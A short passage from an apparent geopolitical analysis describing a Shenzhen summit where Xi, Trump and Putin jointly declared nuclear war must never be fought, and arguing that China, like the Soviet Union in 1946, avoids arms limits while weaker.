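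Xi's position on nuclear weapons suggests how he might respond to a larger American lead. On the same day in Shenzhen, he, Trump and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no talks on reducing their arsenals, which Trump has wanted since his first term. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), China has always refused three-way cuts because it has far fewer weapons than the other two. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, China will discuss a shared danger while it is weaker, but it won't accept limits that might keep it weaker.
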